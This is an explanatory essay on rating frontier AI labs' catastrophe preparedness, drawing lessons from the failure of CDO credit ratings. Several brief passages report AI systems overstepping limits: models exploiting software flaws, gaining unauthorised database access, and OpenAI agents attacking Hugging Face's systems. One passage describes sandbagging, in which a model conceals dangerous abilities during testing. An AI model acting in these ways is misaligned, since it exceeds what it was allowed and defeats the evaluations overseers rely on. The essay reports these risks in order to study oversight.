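# Rating AI labs' preparedness for catastrophe when there is no loss history

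## What a preparedness rating is and why missing loss data matters

A preparedness rating is a published grade of how well an organisation is equipped to prevent or contain a catastrophe. In AI, the organisations graded are frontier labs, companies that develop models at or near the most capable level available. Non-profit groups already publish grades for these companies, and in 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that give private auditors a formal role in checking them. None of these raters has a loss history, a record of past failures used to estimate how frequent and how large future ones will be, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

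Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), for which almost no default data existed. Banks sell these securities in layers, which pay out from a pool of debts and take losses in a fixed order. The agencies gave CDOs the same letter grades they had used for decades on ordinary corporate bonds, which default often enough to provide data. Many of the top CDO grades proved wrong in 2007 and 2008.

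### What a credit rating claims and how an agency checks it

Moody's, in *Credit ratings*, describes its ratings as forward-looking opinions of relative credit risk. Credit risk covers both the chance that a borrower misses a payment and the lender's loss if that happens. Moody's scale runs from Aaa at the top to C at the bottom. The scale of its competitor S&P runs from AAA to D, the grade for a borrower already in default.

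The rating scale is ordinal, according to *What is a rating and what is it not?*, so a grade shows how a borrower ranks relative to others and not a fixed probability of default. The probability of default for a given grade changes with the economy. Among companies rated below investment grade, the riskier half of the S&P scale, 0.91% defaulted in 2007 and 9.89% in 2009.

An agency can still test its ranking against actual defaults. It takes every company that holds a rating on 1 January, follows them for a year, and divides the number of defaults in each grade by the number of companies that started the year in that grade. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) does this for every year from 1981 to 2024, a period with about 3,550 corporate defaults.

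| Grade on 1 January | Average share defaulting within the year | Worst single year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 49.46% |

The averages rise at every step down the scale, as they should if the ranking is sound. S&P Global Ratings also measures the ranking's accuracy with the Gini ratio, which compares the actual ordering with a perfect one. A score of 100% would mean that all the defaults came from the lowest-ranked companies, and a score near zero would mean that the ranking was no better than chance. The long-run average is 82.9% for defaults within one year and 69.2% for defaults within seven, so the grades keep most of their predictive power over the longer period.

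In 44 years, no company that began a year at AAA defaulted during that year. Confidence in the grade comes from other data. According to S&P Global, 0.34% of AAA companies default within five years, and default rates rise steadily in the rows below AAA, which makes a very low rate at the top believable. A rater of frontier labs is in roughly the position of an agency that has only the one-year AAA figures and can't easily tell whether the absence of defaults reflects good ratings or luck.

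Without a loss history, a rater cannot say how often losses occur at each grade or test whether higher grades are safer than lower ones. The rater also cannot improve the method in the usual way, by studying the borrowers it misjudged. The grade itself does not show these problems. Moody's, in *Rating Symbols and Definitions*, places structured finance (the family of securities that includes CDOs) on the same global scale as companies and governments, so an investor sees the same letters on both. But the five-year default rate that S&P Global gives for AAA structured finance is 3.49%, about ten times the corporate figure. A report from the BIS, the Basel institution that serves central banks, lists limited historical data among the things that made the rating models riskier, though missing data was not the only cause of the gap in default rates.

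### Frontier labs, safety frameworks and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI companies can be defined by their systems' performance or by the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 elementary calculations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A state department recommends each year whether the Act's definitions need changing. A company that trains efficiently could meet the performance definition but not the computing one. Either definition covers on the order of ten companies.

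A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Labs give it names such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. According to the paper, a good framework first sets the level of risk that the company will accept. It then pairs thresholds, so that if a model reaches a measurable level of dangerous ability, the company's safeguards must reach a matching measurable standard. For example, a lab might commit that once a model can give a novice serious help in making a pathogen, it will not release the model until its filters block nearly all such requests in testing. If the lab cannot meet the standard, it should pause development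 or release. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

Catastrophic risk covers large-scale misuse, in which people use a model to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the authority of its developer or user and they cannot stop it. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of its developer's control.

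That threshold is low compared with what many researchers fear, and the range extends to human extinction. This matters for rating because an event near the bottom of the range would be terrible but would leave survivors, investigators and data, while extinction would leave no one to investigate.

There is some record of incidents below the threshold for catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 requires labs to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. These summaries may become the field's closest equivalent to a default study, although it is hard to know how much minor incidents reveal about major ones.

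Governments that act early on AI may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Grading labs before better data exists has the same weakness as making rules early. The case for doing it anyway is that people are already deciding whether to trust these companies.

### Who judges the labs now

Public scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index, grade labs from the outside. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 index, largely on public material, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Contracted evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or review a lab's own risk reports on terms they negotiate with each lab. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation,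 test some models before release. Licensed verifiers are the newest kind. Under SB 813, California will approve private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Other states are taking similar steps. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits and that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

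Of these bodies, only the ones that publish scorecards produce something like a credit rating. Evaluators and institutes mostly write reports, and a verifier may only attest that a lab meets a standard. But an attestation is also a grade, either pass or fail, and anyone who relies on it needs to know what it is based on.

### Where the comparison with CDOs holds

Frontier labs, like CDOs, are new to the people who rate them. Tests that reliably measure what an assessor wants to know are still notoriously hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and experts agree on little about which risks are key or how they might arise. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

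When there are few failures to count, a rater has to reason from a model of how failure would happen. For a CDO, this was a mathematical model of how likely the borrowers in the pool were to default together. For a lab, it may be a chain of estimated probabilities, or only a checklist that someone believes is connected with safety. A checklist is also a model, because it assumes that the listed items are the ones that would prevent a disaster.

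The rater also depends on the party it rates. The banks that put CDOs together chose and paid the rating agencies. In AI, Brundage and colleagues' survey of current practice found that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill to see anything the public cannot, and sometimes rely on them for funding as well. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI supplied the work's computing credits, worth about $400,000, free of charge, and the investigators' tool was a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The case shows that an investigation of this size can depend on the generosity of the company under investigation, though it does not show that METR's findings were wrong.

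### Where the comparison fails

The plainest difference is the number of things to rate. S&P's record begins in 1981 with 1,349 companies, and the agencies rated CDO tranches (the layers of a CDO) by the thousand. About ten labs are too few to produce statistics like those in the table above. Companies in the BBB grade default at an average rate of 0.14% a year, or one default for roughly every 700 companies followed for a year. If labs failed at that rate, a rater who followed ten of them would wait about 70 years to see one failure. The advantage of a small group is that a rater can spend months on each lab, which no agency could do for thousands of securities.

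A lab can also change its conduct in response to a grade, tightening its security after a poor one or dropping a burdensome commitment after a good one. Households, by contrast, do not repay their mortgages more reliably because an agency has downgraded the pool that contains their loans. By prompting a lab to improve, a preparedness rating might reduce the risk it describes, which is a strong reason to publish one. But the lab might also learn which items the rater checks and improve little else. AI models add a difficulty with no parallel in finance, because an advanced system might conceal dangerous abilities during testing, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Researchers call this sandbagging.

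Investors can check a bond's credit rating against its price, which falls when they begin to doubt the borrower, whether or not the agency has changed the grade. This check was weaker for CDOs, which traded much less. There is almost no such check on a lab's catastrophic risk, because its share price reflects the profits that investors expect, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. Insurance premiums could in principle provide a check, but some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, as Brundage and colleagues note.

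The last and most serious difference is that, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards. Other dangerous industries built their safety rules on their accidents. The United States required approval of new drugs before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, and aviation standards rose sharply after airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Investors who lost money on AAA-rated CDOs survived, as did the rating agencies, which could revise their methods. This difference applies only to the worst outcomes, but those are the ones people most want graded.

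The differences limit how much of the CDO experience carries over, but three of its failures seem likely to recur wherever a rater works without a loss history: reliance on models, conflicts of interest and overconfidence. When there are no defaults to check the model against, its errors carry through to the grade. A rater that needs the rated party's money or permission has a reason to settle doubtful points in that party's favour. A familiar letter grade looks equally reliable whether it rests on a few assumptions or on forty years of default data.

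## How agencies rated CDOs and why the ratings failed

A bank makes a CDO by putting a pool of debts, such as bonds or mortgages, into a separate company, which sells claims on the pool to investors in tranches. When borrowers default, the junior tranche takes the losses until it is worthless, and then the next tranche up takes them. The senior tranche loses money only after every tranche below it is worthless.

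### How pooling turns risky debts into AAA securities

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains the arithmetic with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche loses its dollar only if both do. If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default (0.1 × 0.1), a tenth of each bond's risk, and the junior tranche has a 19% chance. With three bonds and three tranches, the chances from senior to junior are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two of the three tranches are safer than the underlying bonds.

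All of this depends on the bonds defaulting independently. Default correlation measures how far they don't. If p is each bond's chance of default and p(both) is the chance that both default, then:

default correlation = (p(both) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

A correlation of 0 means the bonds are independent. A correlation of 1 means they always default together, so the senior tranche has the same 10% chance of default as each bond. At a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives the senior tranche a 2.8% chance of default, nearly three times the figure for independent bonds, although neither bond is any riskier.

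A bank can also repeat the process on tranches it finds hard to sell. Suppose it pools the junior tranche described above, which has a 19% chance of default, with an identical junior tranche from another pair of bonds. The senior tranche of this new pool defaults only if both junior tranches do, which has a 3.6% chance of happening if the bonds default independently. Bankers call a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared.

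Mortgage CDOs had this double structure even when they weren't called CDO-squareds. Lenders made home loans, many of them to subprime borrowers, whose credit records were too weak for the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. Banks pooled the loans and sold tranches of the pool as mortgage-backed securities. CDO managers then bought the middle tranches of many such pools, typically rated around BBB, and used them to back a new set of tranches, most of which were rated AAA. A former Goldman Sachs analyst interviewed for *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) called this "creating filet mignon AAAs out of BB manure".

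*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examines 534 asset-backed CDOs (CDOs that hold other pooled securities) from 2005 to 2007. They held about 150 securities on average. Roughly 70% of the holdings were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that were also backed by housing. About three quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

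### Moody's binomial expansion technique

An agency can rate a company's bonds by studying that company alone. To rate a tranche, it must estimate the probability of each level of loss across the whole pool, which depends on how much the debts tend to default together.

Moody's began using the binomial expansion technique in 1996. *CDO rating methodology* (Fender and Kiff 2004) explains that the analyst replaces the real pool with a simpler imaginary one, in which every bond is the same size, has the same chance of default and defaults independently of the others. The imaginary pool contains fewer bonds to make up for the assumption of independence. A hundred bonds that tend to fail together might offer only as much diversification as ten independent ones, so the analyst models them as ten. Moody's calls the number of bonds in the imaginary pool the diversity score.

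In the original version, analysts worked out the score by counting companies in each industry. One company in an industry scores 1, two score 1.5, three score 2 and six score 3, so each additional company in the same industry adds less. A pool of 60 equal holdings, spread evenly over ten industries, scores 30. The chance that exactly j bonds default in an imaginary pool of D bonds, each with default probability p, then comes from the binomial formula:

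P(j) = D! / (j! × (D − j)!) × p^j × (1 − p)^(D − j)

For each possible number of defaults, the analyst works out what the tranche would lose and multiplies that loss by the probability of that many defaults. The sum of the results is the tranche's expected loss, which the analyst converts into a letter grade using a table.

In *Statement of Gary Witt*, Witt (2010) gave a worked example to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US body that investigated the crash. He had been a managing director in Moody's CDO group until September 2005. A pool holds 100 BBB bonds of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of default, and a senior tranche has first claim on $70 million. With a diversity score of 10, the pool is modelled as ten bonds of $10 million. Assuming that a default wipes out the whole bond, the senior tranche loses money only if four or more of the ten default. The probability of that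 is about 1 in 900, which corresponds to about Aa2, two steps below the top grade. With a diversity score of 20, the probability falls to about 1 in 30,000, which is clearly Aaa. The real bonds are the same in both calculations, so the rating improves only because the analyst has a higher opinion of how well they diversify one another.

Fender and Kiff compared the method with a full simulation and found that it understated the senior tranche's expected loss whenever debts were correlated, by a factor of four in their most correlated example. Moody's compensated for this known bias by multiplying the default probability by 1.5 when it rated Aaa tranches, with smaller multipliers for lower grades. In most of Fender and Kiff's cases, this raised the estimate above the simulation's expected loss.

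### Simulation with assumed correlations

S&P introduced a simulation model for CDOs in 2001. Fitch, the third large agency, and Moody's later adopted similar models. In each run, the computer draws a random number for every debt in the pool to represent the change in the value of the borrower's assets. The borrower defaults if the number falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that defaults occur as often as the debt's grade implies. The analyst also chooses how strongly the draws are correlated. The computer adds up the losses and applies them to the tranches in order. After a very large number of runs, the analyst can see how often each tranche loses money and how much.

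The standard way to link the draws was the normal copula, which is based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. Witt disliked it because that distribution was "famous among statisticians for having thin tails", meaning it gives very little probability to extreme outcomes such as mass defaults. In 2004 Witt published an alternative that built correlation directly into the binomial method, but in June 2005 Moody's management chose the normal copula for mortgage CDOs. Witt still thought the copula was better than treating the bonds as independent.

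Simulation makes better use of a correlation estimate than the binomial method does, but somebody still has to supply the estimate. Fender and Kiff show how much the rating depends on that estimate. Their example is a $600 million pool of 60 BB- debts in ten industries, with a senior tranche protected against the first $50 million of losses. If the correlation between companies' asset values is 30% within an industry and zero between industries, the senior tranche's expected loss rounds to zero, which maps to AAA. Raising the correlation between industries to 20% raises the expected loss to 0.068%, which maps to BBB+, seven steps lower.

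Fender and Kiff took the lenient pair of numbers from S&P's published method and used the strict pair as a rough approximation of Fitch's. They did not conclude that the two agencies' actual grades differed this much, because other parts of the rating process might have narrowed the gap. Among tranches with more than one rating, the average difference was at most 0.15 of a step. But that figure leaves out low ratings that the bank asked about but didn't buy, so it probably understates how much the agencies disagreed. Their paper came out in November 2004, early enough for investors to have acted on its warning about model risk.

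### Where the inputs came from

Both methods need a default probability for each debt in the pool, an estimate of how much a lender recovers after a default, and a correlation between defaults. For mortgage securities, none of these came from a record that included a national fall in house prices.

The agencies based the default probability of each security in the pool on its existing rating. According to Witt, Moody's analysts converted the rating into a probability with tables compiled from Moody's long-term rating performance. Fitch's CDO model used a similar table, drawn from the history of corporate bonds. A BBB tranche of a subprime mortgage pool therefore received much the same default probability as a BBB company, though almost nothing was known about whether the two behaved alike.

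The grade on the mortgage security came from an earlier model based on recent house prices. Coval and colleagues recount a conference call in March 2007 in which an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what would happen if its assumption of steadily rising prices were wrong. Fitch's staff replied that the model would start to fail if prices stayed flat for a long time. They said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% over an extended period, it would "break down completely", and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. There had been no large national decline in house prices since the Great Depression, and Witt says that Moody's models also relied on fairly recent data and so assumed that one would not happen.

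Subprime lending on this scale was also new. Lenders made about $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when subprime loans made up 22% of all new US mortgages. Over the same decade, borrowers' credit quality fell and more loans came with little or no proof of income. Even a careful study of past subprime defaults would therefore have relied on data from borrowers with stronger credit, during better market conditions.

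Recovery estimates had a similar weakness. Fender and Kiff observe that recoveries fall in bad years, when defaults are already high, and that the agencies' assumptions did not fully allow for this. During the crisis, forced sales of repossessed assets pushed prices down further, and lenders recovered less than the models had predicted.

The correlations were closest to pure judgement. For corporate debts, S&P estimated them from past defaults, while Moody's and Fitch used how closely companies' share prices moved together. But mortgage pools have no share price, and pooled securities had hardly ever defaulted. Moody's acknowledged in a 2000 methodology paper, which Witt quotes, that its assumptions rested on "a priori views" of how closely different kinds of asset were related. Witt writes that "little data was available so little data was used", and describes the numbers as educated guesses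 that came out of conversations with analysts in other departments.

In Witt's reconstruction, the guesses included a 14% default correlation between two subprime mortgage securities, 3% between a subprime and a prime one, and zero between home and commercial mortgages. As a rule of thumb, the diversity score of a large pool of similar securities can't exceed 1 divided by their average correlation. A pool of subprime securities therefore counted as at most seven independent bonds, however many it contained. But if half the pool was prime, the average correlation fell to about 8.5%, and the pool could count as nearly twelve. The higher score was justified only if prime and subprime borrowers would get into trouble at different times, and a national fall in house prices affects both.

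Moody's replaced these numbers in June 2005 with estimates from a more systematic study, since more data existed by then. The new correlation between subprime and prime securities from different years was 4%, but it measures asset values, not defaults, so it is not directly comparable with the old 3%. Witt concedes that both the old and new correlations were too low in hindsight, but says that substantially higher ones would have been hard to justify from the data at the time.

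Meanwhile the pools were becoming less diverse. A typical asset-backed CDO from 1999 to 2002 held about a third of its money in residential mortgage securities and the rest in commercial mortgages, credit cards, aircraft leases and other assets. Several of those other assets suffered heavy losses after September 2001 and the end of the technology boom. Witt recalls that buyers responded by concentrating on property, which seemed safer because it had no record of losses.

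### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues simulated how far a grade moves when an input is slightly wrong. They began with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, which corresponds to a BB+ grade, just below investment grade. A bond that defaults pays back half its value. The default correlation is 20% within a pool and zero between pools.

Each pool has three tranches. The junior tranche takes the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche takes losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche takes any beyond that. Each default costs the pool 0.5%, so the middle tranche loses nothing until more than 12 of the 100 bonds have defaulted, and the senior tranche loses nothing until more than 24 have. On average, five default. Under these assumptions, the senior tranche, which makes up 88% of the pool, earns an AAA rating. The middle tranche has a 2.07%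 chance of default and earns BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared with the same 6% and 12% boundaries. Its middle and senior tranches both earned AAA ratings. With the original senior tranches included, almost 94% of the money invested in below-investment-grade bonds had a AAA rating.

The next step was to change one input at a time and rate the tranches again.

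| Tranche | Original grade | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB- | B+ | CCC | CC | BB- | B+ |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A+ | BBB- | A+ | BBB- |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB- | Below the scale | Below the scale | B+ | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B- | AAA | AAA |

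A rise in the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would move the bonds themselves only from BB+ to BB-. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared drops nine steps, from AAA to BBB-. At 10% it loses half its expected payoff. The original senior tranche is much sturdier than its grade suggests: it falls to A+ when the default probability doubles, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. Top grades correspond to such small probabilities of default that a tiny change is enough to cross several boundaries. (The grades here are from the paper's table. Its text places the senior tranche's fall to BBB- at a default probability of 20%, not 12.5%.)

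The bottom row of the table is the most troubling for a rater, because an analyst who tested the senior tranche of the CDO-squared against moderate errors would have found nothing wrong. The tranche keeps its AAA rating when the default probability doubles or the correlation triples, but it falls to B- when the default probability reaches 12.5%.

The example still understates the risk of real mortgage CDOs, because Coval and colleagues kept the correlation between the 40 pools at zero throughout. Those CDOs combined pools of loans from the same regions and years.

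Pooling also changed the kind of risk that investors held. In a large pool, one borrower's default makes little difference, so the remaining risk is that something hurts all the borrowers at once. A senior tranche therefore fails mainly in a severe downturn, when investors can least afford the loss, whereas an ordinary corporate bond can fail in any year for reasons specific to its issuer. Both can have the same letter grade if their chance of default is the same, because the grade reflects only that chance and not the circumstances in which default is likely.

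### What happened to the grades

By 2007, about 60% of structured finance products had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured finance tranches between January 2007 and September 2008, by Benmelech and Dlugosz's count, and nearly a third of them had been rated AAA.

The size of the downgrades was more unusual than their number. The average downgrade was 4.7 steps in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. In 2002, a severe year for corporate bonds, Moody's downgraded about 30% of those it rated, but by an average of only 1.8 steps. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that the corporate ratings had matched the underlying risk well and that the structured finance ratings had been too high from the start. They also counted 19,421 tranches that fell eight steps or more at any time since 1983.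 Of these, 86% dated from 2006 to 2008, and AAA was the most common starting rating.

Asset-backed CDOs were among the worst performers. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the asset-backed CDO tranches it had rated, and 14% of those initially rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up below investment grade. The collateral collapsed too. An index of 20 BBB mortgage securities backed by subprime loans from the first half of 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

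Benmelech and Dlugosz put the resulting write-downs at financial institutions at $218 billion, or 42% of all the crisis write-downs they recorded.

### AAA tranches larger than the model allowed

A rating committee could also depart from its agency's model, and at one agency it usually did. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses the records of 916 CDOs from one of the three large agencies, which it does not name. The records showed what share of each CDO the agency's own model would have allowed at AAA, and the paper compares this with the share actually rated AAA.

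They first checked that the agency's model produced sensible results. They ran a simple simulation with the agency's inputs, and the AAA shares it produced had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's. The correlation between the model's AAA shares and the final ones was only 0.49. The final share was higher than the model's in 84% of cases, and on average the agency granted AAA to an additional 12.1% of the CDO.

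The agency made the largest additions to the AAA share of the CDOs that did worst under the model. For the bottom fifth, the AAA share under the model was 42.6%, and the agency raised it by 26.8 percentage points to 69.4%. For the top fifth, the share under the model was 85.3%, and the agency added essentially nothing. The adjustments reduced the gap between the weakest and strongest pools from about 43 percentage points to 16.

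Griffin and Tang tested for factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or an insurance policy protecting investors, and found that these did not explain the adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which is hard to reconcile with the committees knowing something the model had missed.

The agency also departed, less visibly, from its published limit on how likely an AAA tranche could be to default. Of the CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met that limit, and more than nine in ten met only the looser limit for AA. After that date, most new CDOs complied exactly. Using the looser limit made the AAA tranche only about 2.7% larger, but many CDOs were right at the limit of what the rules permitted. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and limits, it would have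 rated the AAA tranches BBB on average.

The model's output was a better guide than the final grades, but it shared the weaknesses of every model that relied on a short and favourable history. Luo, Tang and Wang studied those weaknesses in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (2009), using a different kind of model that includes a hidden factor, which changes over time and raises or lowers every borrower's chance of default. Analysts can't observe this factor directly but can estimate it from how defaults cluster. Including it in the analysis of 279 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004 made their AAA tranches 12% smaller on average than in the agency's result.

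The hidden factor also helped identify the CDOs that would fail. Among AAA tranches of asset-backed CDOs, about 80% of those the model marked as high-risk were later downgraded, and none of those it marked as low-risk were. The test benefits from hindsight because the model dates from 2008, so no agency could have used it when rating these securities. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem was the structure of the agencies' models, not only their inputs.

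Luo and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether a longer history would have helped. It often would have, but not always, because the estimates depended on the economic conditions the data covered. With another five years of rising house prices, the analysts would have become more confident but learned little about what would happen if prices fell.

### Bad collateral, bad models or bad incentives

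If fees corrupted the CDO ratings, a rater of AI labs can avoid the main danger by taking no money from the labs. But if the agencies failed because they had to guess a number that nobody could estimate, an honest rater with no conflicts of interest could fail in the same way.

The simplest explanation is that the mortgages were bad. Barnett-Hart's study, an undergraduate thesis with hand-collected data on 735 asset-backed CDOs, found that the type and age of the collateral explained more of the difference in performance than anything else. CDOs with many subprime mortgages from 2006 and 2007 did worst. The bank that assembled the CDO also mattered, even after controlling for collateral. J.P. Morgan's CDOs did badly, while Goldman Sachs's were among the best. Witt similarly argues that loan quality fell and that almost everyone's models failed to detect it.

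Bad mortgages explain why the CDOs lost money, but not why agencies rated so much of them AAA. An agency can rate a bad pool correctly by allowing it a smaller AAA tranche. Barnett-Hart found that very different pools had strikingly similar AAA shares. She also found that the cushion of lower tranches, which absorbs losses before the AAA tranches do, shrank from an average of 25% in 2002 to less than 15% in 2007, while the collateral got worse.

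The case for blaming the models is stronger. The same agencies rated corporate bonds, and the borrowers paid for those ratings too, yet corporate ratings held up well in 2002. Unlike CDO ratings, they were based on decades of defaults and did not need a correlation estimate. Coding mistakes also contributed, notably to the ratings of a later and more complex product, the CPDO, but they were a minor cause.

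The comparison with corporate bonds is confounded, though, because banks could design CDOs around the rating model more easily than a company can restructure itself to suit one. The banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, as Griffin and Tang note, and could adjust a deal until it just passed. Witt, who defends publishing the method, accepts that issuers who know it will build their deals to fit it. If a model overrates one kind of asset, banks will tend to fill their pools with that asset, so the model's errors do not average out across deals.

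There is plenty of evidence that the agencies had bad incentives. Structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006. In an email that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later published, an analyst worried that her agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Witt recalls taking an unusually thorough lawyer off Goldman Sachs's deals after the bank asked for someone else. He also recalls failing to recruit a skilled analyst from a consulting firm because Moody's would not pay another $20,000. He says he did not think at the time that the ratings were wrong, but that the company was not spending nearly enough to get them right.

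It is less certain how much those pressures changed the grades. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which fits the theory that banks shopped for the most generous agency. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, and many of those also failed. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Commission had found no evidence that the agency compromised its standards to please issuers.

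In Moody's defence, Witt points out that investors were just as confident. The extra interest they demanded on AAA mortgage CDOs fell from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 by June 2005, which would be odd if they could see standards slipping. But many investors relied on the ratings rather than their own analysis, which weakens this evidence because their confidence partly reflected the agencies' own.

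The models probably explain most of the failure, because even without the upward adjustments they allowed large AAA tranches on pools that a single fall in house prices could ruin. The incentives help explain why the errors were so consistently in one direction. With no defaults to study, an analyst who wanted a higher correlation had no evidence for it, and a higher correlation would have lost the agency business. Witt recalls that past data was almost always the only objective ground for changing a method. Without a loss history, existing assumptions therefore tended to stay in place.

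Coval and colleagues suggest that agencies could have included their uncertainty about the inputs in the calculation, instead of treating one value for each input as known. In the two-bond example, an analyst who is certain that the bonds are independent gives the senior tranche a 1% chance of default. An analyst who is 90% sure of that, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the bonds always default together, should give it 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). More than half of that risk comes from the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong. If agencies had rated this way, they would have given far fewer AAA ratings, and banks would have had less to sell.

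## Choosing what the grade will measure

Raters of AI labs have not agreed on what a grade describes. The credit rating agencies at least agreed that a CDO grade described a tranche's chance of default or its expected loss. A lab can publish an excellent safety framework and ignore it, or take careful precautions that it never writes down, so two competent raters can disagree if one reads the framework and the other looks at the lab's conduct. Before gathering evidence, a rater has to decide whether to grade written commitments, observed practice, rank among peers or the probability of catastrophe.

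### What each kind of grade can support

Written commitments are the easiest to grade because the documents are public and a critic can look up the sentence behind any score. Such a grade supports the claim that a company has promised something specific, but not that the company keeps the promise or that keeping it would be enough.

A lab can score well for its promises without following them in practice, as Elon Musk's company xAI shows. *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is a scoring sheet from an earlier AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gave xAI 75% for stating, partly in numbers, how much risk the company would accept, and gave none of the other four companies more than 10%. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI still released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's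 tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI also dropped its draft framework's capability thresholds from the final version, and Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

A rater can instead grade what labs do and how their models behave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of its own behavioural tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with openly downloadable models doing worst. Such results support claims about one model under test conditions, so they are not yet a grade for the company, whose other models may behave differently. They also provide little evidence about the next model or about situations the testers did not think of.

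Ranking is simpler in one respect, because the rater only has to decide which of two labs is better. A rank helps a customer or a job applicant choose between labs. But it doesn't show whether even the best lab is good enough, and a lab's rank can improve while its practices get worse. Alibaba Cloud came last of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and sixth of nine in the next edition (2026), although its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Credit ratings are rankings too, but S&P can attach a historical default rate to each grade.

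Most readers would like to know the probability of catastrophe, which a regulator could compare with the risk from a nuclear plant and an insurer could price. Nobody has an accepted way to estimate it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews five research traditions, draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and sets out an agenda of open questions. The labs don't supply the inputs for an estimate either, since none of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

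The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how dangerous a lab's models are. A careless company with a weak model may be less likely to cause one than a careful company with the most capable model. The French company Mistral came last in the July 2026 Index, but that doesn't make it the most likely source of a catastrophe.

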